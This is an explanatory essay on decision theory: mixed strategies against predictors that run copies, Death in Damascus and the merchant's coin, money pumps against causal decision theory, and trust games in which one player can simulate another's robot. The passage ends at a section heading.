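The larger solution is p = 0.999833, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal admits that this gain is underwhelming, but it shows that randomizing can help. He also uses the result to argue against the idea that you and your copies are one person who must always make the same choice.

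### The same mix from the inside

So far we have compared mixes from the outside. The chooser must decide without knowing which of the four instances she is, so she has a one-in-four chance of being real. If she is a copy, her act changes the forecast only when the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of a draw that selects one box over a draw that selects two is therefore

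¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000.

This is a quarter of the derivative in the outside calculation, so it is zero at the same p. At p = 0.999833 she has no reason to regret either result of her draw. EDT and CDT agree here because Neal assumes that her p screens off her draw from what the other instances do. He also assumes that she expects them to use the same p, which he acknowledges is a simplification.

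If p is slightly higher, the other two copies are less likely to disagree, so two-boxing looks better and she has a reason to lower p again. If p is slightly lower, they are more likely to disagree, and she has a reason to raise it. Certain one-boxing is not stable in this way because the other two copies never disagree at p = 1. A single copy then can't change the forecast, so she might as well take both boxes.

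If p falls below 0.999833, she returns to that value only if p is still above 0.000167, the equation's other solution. Neal says that she would return from any lower p, which isn't quite true. Below 0.000167, the copies disagree so rarely that two-boxing looks better, and lowering p makes them disagree even less often. She ends up at p = 0, where she expects every copy to take both boxes and has no reason to do otherwise. This outcome is also stable, but she gets only $1,000.

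A mix is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once you are certain you have settled on it. Both p = 0.999833 and p = 0 are ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues explain why the inside view can support a bad mix as well as the best one. When the predictor's forecast depends only on what copies do, a mix is ratifiable for CDT exactly when no small shift towards either act would initially raise the outside payoff. The best mix always meets this condition, but other mixes may too.

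Their example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One player faces a twin who decides twice. Each time, the twin runs three copies of the player and usually follows the majority. The player does best by cooperating with probability 0.88. But cooperating with probability 0.36 is also ratifiable, even though it gives her the lowest expected payoff of any mix.

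The difference between ratifiable mixes and the best mix also matters for computation. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study games in which a player can forget what she has already done, as if she were several copies. They prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method always works. They also prove that even approximating the best strategy is hard. Neal's problem has only one number to choose, so we can simply compare the payoffs at p = 0 and p = 0.999833.

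The inside calculation becomes more controversial if you don't know how many copies exist. Suppose the predictor flips a coin and runs three copies if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor runs none and fills the box at random. "Halfers" say that tails still has probability one half, which gives you a 3/8 chance of being a copy. "Thirders" count the expected number of instances, which is one real chooser and an average of 1.5 copies, so they put the chance at 3/5. The thirder's stable mix is p = 0.9997, which is also the best from the outside, but the halfer's is 0.9992. Cooper and colleagues' general result uses a version of the thirder's rule.

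### Adding more copies

Neal stops at three copies, but we can extend his calculation to any odd number n. A copy can change the majority only if the other n − 1 copies are evenly split. If C is the number of ways to divide them into two equal groups, the best p is the larger solution of

n × C × [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2) = 1/1,000.

For 11 copies, C is 252 and the equation becomes 2,772[p(1 − p)]⁵ = 0.001. Neal does not report the figures below for more than three copies, which are new calculations from this equation.

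| Copies | Your chance of being real | Best p | Average gain over certain one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.9998 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 11 | 1/12 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 1/102 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 1/1,002 | 0.571 | $426 |

The inside calculation gives the same best mixes for every n. With more copies, you are more likely to be one of them, but each copy is less likely to decide the vote.

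A predictor that runs more copies learns more about p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, but its forecasts can get worse. With 101 copies, the agent does best at p = 0.703, so the predictor almost always forecasts one-boxing and is wrong about 30 percent of the time.

The trap at p = 0 also gets larger as the predictor runs more copies. With three copies, an agent moves towards two-boxing only if she starts below p = 0.000167. With 101 copies, the threshold rises to 0.297, and with 1,001 it rises to 0.429.

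### From a few samples to the whole distribution

As the number of copies grows, the share that takes one box tends towards p, so a majority vote becomes very reliable for any fixed p other than one half. In the limit, the predictor fills the box whenever p exceeds one half. The best mix moves down towards one half and the gain approaches $500, as under the threshold rule.

But the vote never exactly matches the threshold rule. With 101 copies, a majority takes one box about 98 percent of the time when p = 0.6, but only about 58 percent of the time when p = 0.51. At p = 0.51, the predictor would need roughly 13,500 copies to reach 99 percent. However many copies it runs, the vote is little better than a guess when p is close enough to one half. This is why the chooser always has a best p when the number of copies is finite. It must be far enough above one half to make an empty box very unlikely,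 which the exact threshold rule doesn't require.

Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result. If the probability of a full box changes continuously with p, a predictor can approximate the fill rule to any desired accuracy, for all mixes at once, by running enough copies and applying the rule to the share that one-box. A predictor with enough samples therefore doesn't need to know the distribution, whether the samples come from simulated people or from repeated runs of a language model. If the fill rule has a jump, no number of copies gives a good approximation for every mix.

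Nozick's rule has such a jump at p = 1. A predictor could imitate the rule by filling the box only if all n copies take one box, which has probability pⁿ. Certain one-boxing is then best, as Nozick intended. But the imitation is imperfect for any finite n, because all the copies of a randomizing agent may happen to make the same choice. If the predictor ran 100 copies of an agent with p = 0.999, for example, it would still fill the box about 90 percent of the time.

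A predictor that could read p directly wouldn't make this mistake, but the inside argument may then fail. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for some rules with jumps, CDT cannot endorse the best mix under any reasonable view of which instance you might be. They call a view reasonable if you take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist and give no probability to being in a situation that cannot occur.

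## Should an agent randomize against a predictor that bets against it?

Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being predictable, and even under the most generous fill rule, flipping a coin earns them less than $1,000 extra. But a predictor can also bet against you, for example by sending danger where it expects you to go or hiding money where it expects you not to look. Being unpredictable then helps in the same way as in rock-paper-scissors, yet a CDT agent won't pay even a cent for a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on whether you could make yourself unpredictable for free.

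### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known problem of this kind in 1978. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city you would be in and wrote it in his appointment book, which he must follow. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. If you and Death are in the same city tomorrow, you will die. Otherwise, you will survive. Death is extremely good at predicting what people do.

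Neither staying in Damascus nor going to Aleppo is ratifiable, because whichever you decide to do, Death has probably foreseen it, and you would be safer in the other city.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) values survival at $1,000. Let d be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. CDT values going to Aleppo at 1,000d and staying in Damascus at 1,000(1 − d), so it recommends Aleppo when d is above one half and Damascus when d is below. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the probability that the box is full, but here it depends on d, which changes as you become more inclined to follow the recommendation.

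EDT doesn't have this difficulty. If Death is never wrong, you can expect to die in either city, so EDT is indifferent between them unless one costs more to reach. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) works through a version in which the journey to Aleppo has a small cost, so EDT recommends waiting in Damascus.

### A coin that Death can't foresee

Arif Ahmed's paper "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, he will toss a fair coin and tell you the result. You will then go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Lu explains in *On Dicing with Death* that Death has predicted whether you will accept the offer but can't predict how the coin will land. Accepting raises your chance of survival from almost nothing to one half.

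If the coin costs $1, the payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buy the coin (average) | $499 | $499 |

EDT recommends the coin. If Death is right with probability R about people who choose a city themselves, choosing either city has an expected value of $1,000(1 − R). The coin is better whenever R is above 0.501, and against a perfect predictor an EDT agent would pay almost $500 for it.

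CDT uses the same d for all three options. Going to Aleppo is worth 1,000d and staying is worth 1,000(1 − d). These values add up to $1,000 whatever d is, so at least one city is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth

½ × 1,000d + ½ × 1,000(1 − d) − 1 = $499.

CDT therefore never recommends buying the coin. Making Death more accurate doesn't change this, and neither does lowering the price, unless the coin is free. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse to buy the coin.

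The argument that led CDT to one-box against a predictor that runs copies doesn't give it a reason to buy the coin here. Suppose Death runs one copy of you and goes to the city the copy chooses, or to a random city if the copy buys the coin. If you are the real traveller, Death's location is fixed, and your chances of surviving in the two cities add up to 1. If you are the copy, your choice determines where Death goes, but CDT treats the real traveller's destination as fixed, so her chances of surviving if you choose one city or the other also add up to 1. However likely you think it is that you are the copy, choosing one of the cities therefore gives her at least an even chance of surviving, and the coin gives her no more than that.

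### Why CDT has no use for a coin

The calculation for Death is an example of a general rule. Hold your beliefs about the world fixed, and suppose that two options are worth U and V. A device that selects the first with probability m is worth

mU + (1 − m)V.

This is an average of U and V, so it can't exceed the larger of them. A mix can be as good as its best option only if all the options it might select are equally good.

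Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that standard decision theory permits you to flip a coin when you are indifferent between the options, but never requires you to. It also gives you no reason to prefer a fair coin to a biased one, since every mix of equally good options has the same value. This doesn't fit how people ordinarily behave, since they take some trouble to find a fair coin.

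The rule assumes that randomizing has no effects of its own. In one of Zollman's examples, a judgmental acquaintance offers you a large cookie and a small one. He will think you're greedy if you take the large one and unreasonably modest if you take the small one, but he will think better of you if he sees you flip a coin. CDT recommends flipping the coin, because doing so causes a better result than choosing either cookie directly.

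The rule also assumes that the device determines only one act. Zollman illustrates the alternative with a professor driving home past two identical barns. She should turn after the second, but when she reaches a barn she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home directly is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0 and never turning is worth 1. If she turns at each barn with probability 1/4, her expected payoff is

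3 × ¾ × ¼ + 1 × ¾ × ¾ = 9/8,

which is better than always turning or never turning. The same mix determines what she does at both barns, much as one mix determined what several copies did in the last section.

Neither exception applies to the merchant's coin. EDT can still recommend buying it because where you expect Death to be depends on which option you take. If you choose a city yourself, you expect him to be there, but if you buy the coin, he has only an even chance of choosing the right city. Zollman points out that the coin's value comes from Death's uncertainty about your act, and your own uncertainty is only a side effect. Going to Aleppo for certain would be just as good if Death couldn't predict it.

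### Deliberation that ends in a mix

CDT's advice about Death changes as your expectations about yourself change, so some philosophers, drawing on a model by Brian Skyrms, apply CDT repeatedly while the agent deliberates. You begin with some probability of performing each act and use CDT to calculate how much each act is worth. You then become somewhat more inclined towards the better acts, update your beliefs about the world to match, and calculate again. You continue until your probabilities stop changing.

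Soares and Levinstein give an example in which travelling to Aleppo costs $1 and you begin 90 percent confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and leaving is worth $899. As you become more inclined to leave, you also become more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes leaving less attractive. The process ends when your probability of staying is 0.5005, where both acts are worth $499.50.

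In Ahmed's problem, where travel is free, deliberation ends with a probability of one half for each city and zero for the coin. Lu proves this by noting that two acts can both keep a positive probability only if they are equally good, and that the coin is always worse than the better city.

Philosophers disagree about what you should do when you reach this state. Harper argued in 1986 that only the corresponding mix is rational. Lu quotes him as saying that the agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". James Joyce permits any act that still has a positive probability, and any mix of such acts. Frank Arntzenius thinks decision theory determines only how likely you should think you are to perform each act, not which act is rational.

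Harper's answer relies on ratifiability, an idea associated with Richard Jeffrey. Suppose Death can foresee your mix but not which city it will pick. Once you are certain that you will choose each city with probability one half, you think Death is equally likely to be in either. Both cities and the mix are then worth $500, so you have no reason to change your mind, and the mix is ratifiable. A free coin would therefore be ratifiable, but the merchant's coin isn't, because once you are certain you will buy it, going to either city without buying it is worth $1 more.

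Lu therefore asks why anyone should pay the merchant. You could reason your way to the mixed strategy for free or flip a penny of your own. If Death can't foresee these methods either, this is a good answer to Ahmed, since refusing the merchant's offer saves $1 and leaves you just as likely to survive.

Later work hasn't eliminated the instability. Simon Huttegger used Skyrms's model to argue that EDT and CDT agree once an agent has deliberated properly. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) finds that this reconciliation needs further, questionable assumptions, particularly in Death in Damascus. Neal finds possible instability in "Newcomb insurance", a variant of Newcomb's problem with a sequence of decisions. He argues that only a predictor that simulates people's thoughts could create this problem, and that reasonable ways of resolving it lead CDT to a sensible decision.

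### Can Death foresee how you break the tie?

Harper assumed that Death can't foresee the result of the agent's internal chance device. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, shows that Harper's mix is ratifiable against a predictor that knows only the mix, but not against one that knows the device's result.

Plommer introduces his argument with a bet about two pets. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. You can bet $100 at fair odds that Tim is a cat, or $100 at fair odds that he is a dog. Your friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Each bet is fair on its own, but under this plan you are certain to lose. You can't find the plan's value by averaging the values of the two bets, because Tom's species determines which bet you make and also reveals Tim's species.

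The same thing happens when a predictor knows your sample. In Plommer's game show, a host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicts you won't open, and you get an extra $10 for opening box A. Deliberation ends when your probability of opening A is 11/20. Each box then seems to be worth $55, and Arntzenius and Joyce value the mix at $55 too. But if the host foresees the sample, the box you open never contains the $100, so the mix is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50.

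No other mix does better. If you are certain that you will open A with probability m, the mix is worth 10m. You also think that the $100 is in B with probability m, so CDT values opening B for certain at 100m. That is more than 10m whenever m is above zero, and if m is zero, you would rather open A.

Plommer's correction shows that a mix can be worth even less than the average of its components if the randomizing device correlates unfavorably with the world. It doesn't defend mixing against the averaging argument. Plommer accepts Joyce's account of how likely you should think each act is, and concludes that rationality can't require ratifiability, since nobody can be required to do something impossible. But it is then unclear how you could carry out any decision when settling on it makes you want to do something else.

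The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion about Ahmed's problem in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. He considers four versions, which differ in whether Death can foresee the merchant's coin and whether he can foresee how an undecided traveller will break the tie. With survival worth $1,000 and the coin priced at $1, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT traveller, who remains undecided | EDT traveller |
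|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only the tie-break | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Schwarz says the first two versions are counterexamples to EDT, not CDT. This seems unfair to EDT, because only the CDT traveller in the comparison can leave the decision to an unforeseeable tie-break. If that is an option, EDT recommends it too, since people who do so survive half the time.

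Ahmed needs the third version, in which Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend remaining undecided in this version, although it seems to at first. An undecided traveller knows that she will die, so going straight to either city looks better to her. If she settles on one city, the other looks better, and if she settles on paying for the coin, going straight to a city looks better because it saves the fee. CDT therefore doesn't endorse any choice or any state of indecision.

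Schwarz defends this result with a case in which the merchant will cut off your arms instead of charging a small fee. If you are confident that you will accept, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and lets you keep your arms. The example makes it less obvious that accepting the coin is rational. But a traveller who acted on this reasoning would probably find Death in Aleppo, and Schwarz agrees that going straight to a city would be even worse than accepting the offer.

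He suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or may need a further rule to choose among unstable states. If that rule selects the state with the highest expected payoff, it selects the coin. This repair is workable, but it reaches Ahmed's preferred answer by adding a rule to CDT.

### Is the story coherent?

Lu thinks the troublesome version may be impossible. He asks how Death could know how a CDT traveller's deliberation will end if she can't know it herself. He suggests that Death might fit a statistical model to her past behaviour, but she has never been in this situation before, so the data may not apply. Death might instead simulate her reasoning, but Lu argues that even a perfect simulation would only reach the state in which both cities have a probability of one half, and couldn't reveal which one she will choose.

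The reply about simulation is unconvincing. Something in an undecided traveller's brain still determines which city she ends up in, and if that process is deterministic, a sufficiently detailed simulation can reproduce it. Her final act may look random to her even though Death is certain of it, which is why Soares and Levinstein describe her as flipping a *pseudorandom* coin. The reply about statistics has more force against a Death who never fails, but Ahmed's argument doesn't require Death to be infallible. At a price of $1, EDT favours the coin if Death is right 51 percent of the time.

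Lu also argues that our intuitions about the coin come from a different situation. He describes a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of penalties by watching the kicker's movements. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot at the last instant but leaves a small scar on her hand. CDT recommends using the gadget because it makes the goalkeeper's information useless before he moves.

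Now suppose the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would scar the kicker without helping her. He compares Death to this goalkeeper and suggests that people want the coin because they imagine Death is still watching.

This may well explain part of the coin's appeal. But if the goalkeeper's record holds for kickers who choose a side themselves, those kickers score once in 100 attempts, while kickers who use the gadget score half the time. Someone who thinks the gadget is useless must either doubt the record or think the difference is no reason to use it. This is the same disagreement about correlation and causation as in Newcomb's problem.

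Lu accepts that CDT does badly if the story is coherent and free mixing is impossible, but replies that rationality only requires you to make the best of the situation you are in. Two-boxers can reasonably say this in Newcomb's problem, because they usually face an empty box while one-boxers face a full one. The reply is less convincing here, because everyone who meets Death faces one fatal city and one safe one, and travellers who buy the coin find the safe city more often than those who don't.

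### Choosing for Death's copy as well

Soares and Levinstein propose *functional decision theory* (FDT), which tells you to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs. They argue that a good predictor must use your procedure or something similar. So when you consider going to Aleppo, you should imagine that Death's version of the procedure also picks Aleppo.

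FDT recommends buying the coin. If your procedure selects either city, Death's copy of it selects the same city and you die. If it selects the coin, Death foresees the purchase but not how the coin lands, so you survive half the time. When there is no coin and Aleppo costs $1 to reach, FDT recommends staying in Damascus, since you would die in either place.

EDT gives the same answers, but Soares and Levinstein reject it because it also responds to correlations that they consider irrelevant. In one of their examples, an honest and accurate predictor writes to you demanding $1,000 and says that exactly one of two things is true: either your house is free of termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Termites would cost you $1,000,000. EDT recommends paying, because paying is excellent evidence that you have no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because your decision procedure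 can affect whether you receive such a letter but not whether you have termites.

FDT asks what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, although this is logically impossible. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. FDT's answer is clear if Death runs a copy of you. If he relies on statistics about people like you, it is much less clear that changing your procedure's output would change his prediction.

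Schwarz has another objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks the theory draws its appeal from the idea that agents who do better must be choosing rationally, which he rejects because Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Like Lu's reply, this is a weaker defence against Death, who doesn't give coin buyers better options than anyone else.

Soares and Levinstein also offer a counterexample to CDT that doesn't involve a coin. Besides Aleppo and Damascus, the traveller can climb Mount Olympus. If Death finds her there, she will speak to the gods, which makes the trip worth $500 overall. If he doesn't, the trip is worth −$1. Each city is worth $0 if Death is there and $1,000 if he isn't. Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is, so CDT can't recommend the climb. EDT and FDT recommend it and get $500, while a CDT traveller whose destination Death foresees gets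 nothing. But a traveller who chose between the cities with a free coin that Death couldn't foresee would also get $500 on average, so CDT's poor result still depends on Death foreseeing how the CDT traveller will choose.

### An offer that loses CDT money

A traveller who meets Death hasn't chosen to play, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent chooses to make a losing purchase when it could decline to buy and lose nothing.

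A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows this. In the basic version of the problem, he has no randomizing device that she can't predict.

| Seller's prediction | B1 contains | B2 contains |
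|---|---|---|
| He will buy B1 | $0 | $3 |
| He will buy B2 | $3 | $0 |
| He will buy neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys has a 25 percent chance of containing the money. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying neither.

CDT treats the boxes' contents as fixed. Suppose the buyer thinks that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₀. He thinks that B1 contains money with probability q₀ + q₂ and that B2 does with probability q₀ + q₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + q₀, so at least one is one half or more. CDT therefore assigns buying that box an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and recommends it. After buying the box, he realizes that it is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

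Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can make a profit with any accuracy above one half. If she is right 60 percent of the time, for example, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, one of them still has an expected value of at least $1.125, but the box the buyer chooses contains only 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.90 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 percent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which suggests that people are often predictable enough. A seller can predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she has its source code.

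They then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer already knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats that purchase like any other event he can predict. He expects it to cost him $0.25, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

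A defender of CDT might reply that people often have good reasons to value a choice differently at different times. For example, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines you, but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that this recommendation changes because you can influence the prediction only before the examination. You lose no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

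The buyer could avoid the $0.20 loss by following whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. But this wouldn't help him if the seller made only the original offer, because he would have no earlier decision at which to make a plan.

### Buyers who flip coins

The result changes if the buyer chooses between the boxes by flipping a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. She always fills at least one box, so he finds $3 at least half the time and gains an average of at least $0.50 after paying for the box. EDT recommends buying this way if the coin is available.

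CDT permits flipping the coin only when the buyer thinks both boxes are equally good, and even then it doesn't require it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer could follow CDT and always break ties alphabetically, which would make him perfectly predictable. Ratificationists do better because they require a ratifiable choice, and the only one is to buy each box with probability one half, which makes money.

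The seller can respond with a version of Nozick's rule, leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. Then none of the buyer's options is ratifiable. If he is certain he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he is certain he will buy neither, he expects both to be full and wants to buy one. If he is certain he will flip a coin, he expects both to be empty and wants to buy neither.

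This rule doesn't guarantee the seller a profit, though. A CDT buyer who suspects that she has predicted a coin flip may think that both boxes are empty and keep his dollar. The seller also needs to recognize more than a third of coin flippers to make money from them on average, because a flipper she doesn't recognize gets an average of $1.50 for his dollar.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's more reliable version, the seller watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees him flip a coin. Flipping then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends choosing a box directly. This makes the buyer predictable, and he loses money as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider noticing a coin flip at least as realistic as predicting an ordinary choice. This is plausible for a coin, but less so for a random process inside the buyer's head.

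They also consider a version of CDT in which the buyer uses several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judges each option by whichever set is worst for it. He would buy neither box, since either might well be empty, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Zollman shows that an agent who follows this rule can strictly prefer to flip a coin. If the buyer is sure that at least one box is full and that the seller can't foresee the coin, flipping it to choose a box is worth at least $0.50 under every set of probabilities. But once the coin lands, the box it picked might be empty, and he would rather not buy it.

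As with Nozick's rule, a seller who learned about the buyer only from samples couldn't reliably leave the boxes empty for everyone who randomizes. Suppose she takes two independent draws from his mix. If both draws select the same box, she fills the other one. If both select neither box, she fills both. If the draws differ, she leaves both empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss this seller, but we can calculate what happens. If the buyer chooses each box with probability x, a given box contains money with probability

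x² + (1 − 2x)².

A box is worth its price when this probability is 1/3, which happens at x = 0.237. The buyer should therefore choose each box about 24 percent of the time and buy nothing just over half the time. This mix is ratifiable because every option has an expected gain of $0 once he is certain he will use the mix. The seller makes no profit from him on average.

A ratifiable mix always exists when the predictor relies on a fixed number of independent draws, because the chance of each result changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities. This matters for learning algorithms that can settle only on ratifiable policies, and for buyers who follow CDT.

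## Can an agent be trusted when others see only its probabilities?

Newcomb's predictor gains and loses nothing by filling the box. In ordinary life, someone who tries to predict you usually has more at stake, for example when she is deciding whether to lend you money. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study this situation as a game between Alice and Bob. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay to examine it before she decides how to treat it. They can cooperate most of the time if she learns what the robot will actually do, but cooperation can collapse if she learns only its probabilities, because Bob then prefers a robot that is barely worth trusting.

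### Two ways to examine a robot

Bob's robot may contain a random number generator whose output nobody can foresee. With *pure-strategy simulation*, Alice learns which action the robot will take, including the result of any random draw. With *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns only the probability of each action. "Simulation" is used loosely here, since Alice might learn the same things by reading the robot's source code.

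Suppose the robot plays rock-paper-scissors against Alice, choosing each move with probability 1/3. With mixed-strategy simulation she learns only these probabilities, which don't help her, whereas with pure-strategy simulation she learns the robot's actual move and wins every time.

Now suppose that Bob has three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and he sends one at random. Each move still has probability 1/3, but either kind of simulation now reveals which move the robot will play. Alice examines the robot after Bob has picked it, so his random choice doesn't hide the move from her. She can examine the robot but not Bob, so it matters whether the randomness is inside the robot or in his choice of robot.

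### Trust when Alice can see the action

In the paper's main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which would earn a profit of $40,000. She can trust it or walk out. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate by splitting the profit or defect by stealing her money.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice $20,000, Bob $20,000 | Alice −$100,000, Bob $100,000 |
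| Alice walks out | $0 each | $0 each |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does better with one that defects, so she walks out. This is the only equilibrium outcome, that is, the only one where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to see the action of Bob's robot. Always paying isn't stable. If she always paid, Bob's robots would always cooperate, so she would start saving the fee and trusting them blindly, and Bob would then send one that defects. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) showed that such games nevertheless have an equilibrium that is better for both players, in which each of them randomizes.

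We can calculate this equilibrium for the payoffs above. Let d be the probability that Bob sends a defecting robot and s the probability that Alice examines it. Trusting blindly is worth $20,000 − $120,000d to Alice, and examining is worth $20,000(1 − d) − $2,000. These are equal when d is 2 percent. A cooperating robot earns Bob $20,000 whether or not Alice examines it, and a defecting one earns him an average of $100,000(1 − s). These are equal when s is 80 percent. Alice then averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

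If the fee fell to $1,000, Bob would defect only 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still examine the robot 80 percent of the time. Her rate has to keep Bob indifferent between his robots, and the fee doesn't affect his payoffs.

### Why Bob's robot gets worse

Now suppose that Alice's $2,000 buys only the robot's mix. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it is worth

20,000r − 100,000(1 − r) = 120,000r − 100,000.

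If Bob's robot always cooperates, he earns $20,000. If it cooperates 99 percent of the time, trusting it is still worth $18,800 to Alice on average, so she would trust it, and Bob would average $20,800. He can gain more by further lowering r, the probability that the robot cooperates. At 85 percent, trusting the robot earns Alice just enough to cover her fee. But she has already paid the fee when she decides whether to trust, so Bob can lower r to 100/120, or 83.3 percent. (The paper prints 83.5 percent.) Trusting the robot then earns her nothing on average. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she breaks ties in Bob's favour, so he averages $33,333.

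Alice can foresee all this. Whatever she does, Bob is at least as well off with the 83.3 percent robot as with a more cooperative one. She therefore can't expect to find a robot that would repay her fee, and she doesn't look. If she doesn't look, Bob prefers a robot that always defects, so she walks out and both get nothing.

Changing how Alice breaks ties wouldn't help much. If she walked out whenever she was indifferent, Bob could raise r slightly and she would trust the robot for a tiny profit.

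Bob's freedom to choose a mix has cost him $20,000. He would do better if he could commit in advance to using robots whose actions Alice can predict. For example, he might use a pseudorandom generator and give Alice the seed. She could then learn the robot's action by examining it, which is enough to support the equilibrium in which Bob's robots cooperate 98 percent of the time.

### Committing to a mix

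A *Stackelberg leader* commits to a strategy before the other player responds. If Bob leads and can commit only to a single action, he commits to cooperating, and each player gets $20,000. If he can commit to a mix, he commits to cooperating with 83.3 percent probability. Alice still trusts the robot, but Bob gets the whole benefit.

In mixed-strategy simulation, unlike in this arrangement, the follower has to pay to see the leader's commitment. In the trust game, Bob's best commitment leaves Alice with no profit to cover the fee. Lowering the fee doesn't help, because she would gain nothing from seeing the commitment even if it were free. She needs some way to make Bob settle on a higher r.

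### Partial trust

Kovařík and colleagues give Alice a third option: trusting the robot partially. She might secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Each player then gets $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, it takes only $25,000. The robot can't tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially.

Partial trust is worth 10,000r − 25,000(1 − r), or 35,000r − 25,000. It is as good as full trust when

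120,000r − 100,000 = 35,000r − 25,000,

which gives r = 75/85, or 88.2 percent. (The paper prints 88.3 percent, with a misprint in the fraction.) Alice prefers full trust above this point. Below it, she prefers partial trust until r falls to 71.4 percent, and then she walks out.

Bob now has a reason to stop at 88.2 percent. He averages $29,400 there if Alice trusts the robot fully. If he makes the robot slightly worse, she switches to partial trust and his average falls to $11,800. Lowering the robot further, to 71.4 percent, would raise his average only to $14,300. Alice makes $5,900 by trusting an 88.2 percent robot, which is more than her fee.

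If Bob always sent this robot, Alice wouldn't need to examine it. In equilibrium, he therefore sends it 92 percent of the time, and the other 8 percent of the time he sends a robot that always defects. Alice examines the robot 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without looking. With the paper's payoffs, this equilibrium exists for any fee below about $4,760. The table compares the best equilibria when the fee is $2,000.

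| Alice's options | What she can learn | How often Bob's robots would cooperate | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or walk out | The action | 98% | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Trust or walk out | The mix | No trust | $0 | $0 |
| Partial trust as well | The action | 98% | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Partial trust as well | The mix | 81% | $3,400 | $17,200 |

Partial trust helps because it reduces Alice's possible loss by a larger proportion than her possible gain. With full trust she risks $100,000 to make $20,000, but with partial trust she risks $25,000 to make $10,000. An option that halved both amounts wouldn't help, since she could already get the same result on average by tossing a coin to choose between trusting fully and walking out.

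Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies when Alice can choose among several levels of trust, and at least one lower level has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. Bob must also gain enough from full trust that he wouldn't rather make the robot worse and accept less trust. Under these conditions, if looking at the mix reduces Alice's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they could reach without it.

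### When the robot sees Alice's move

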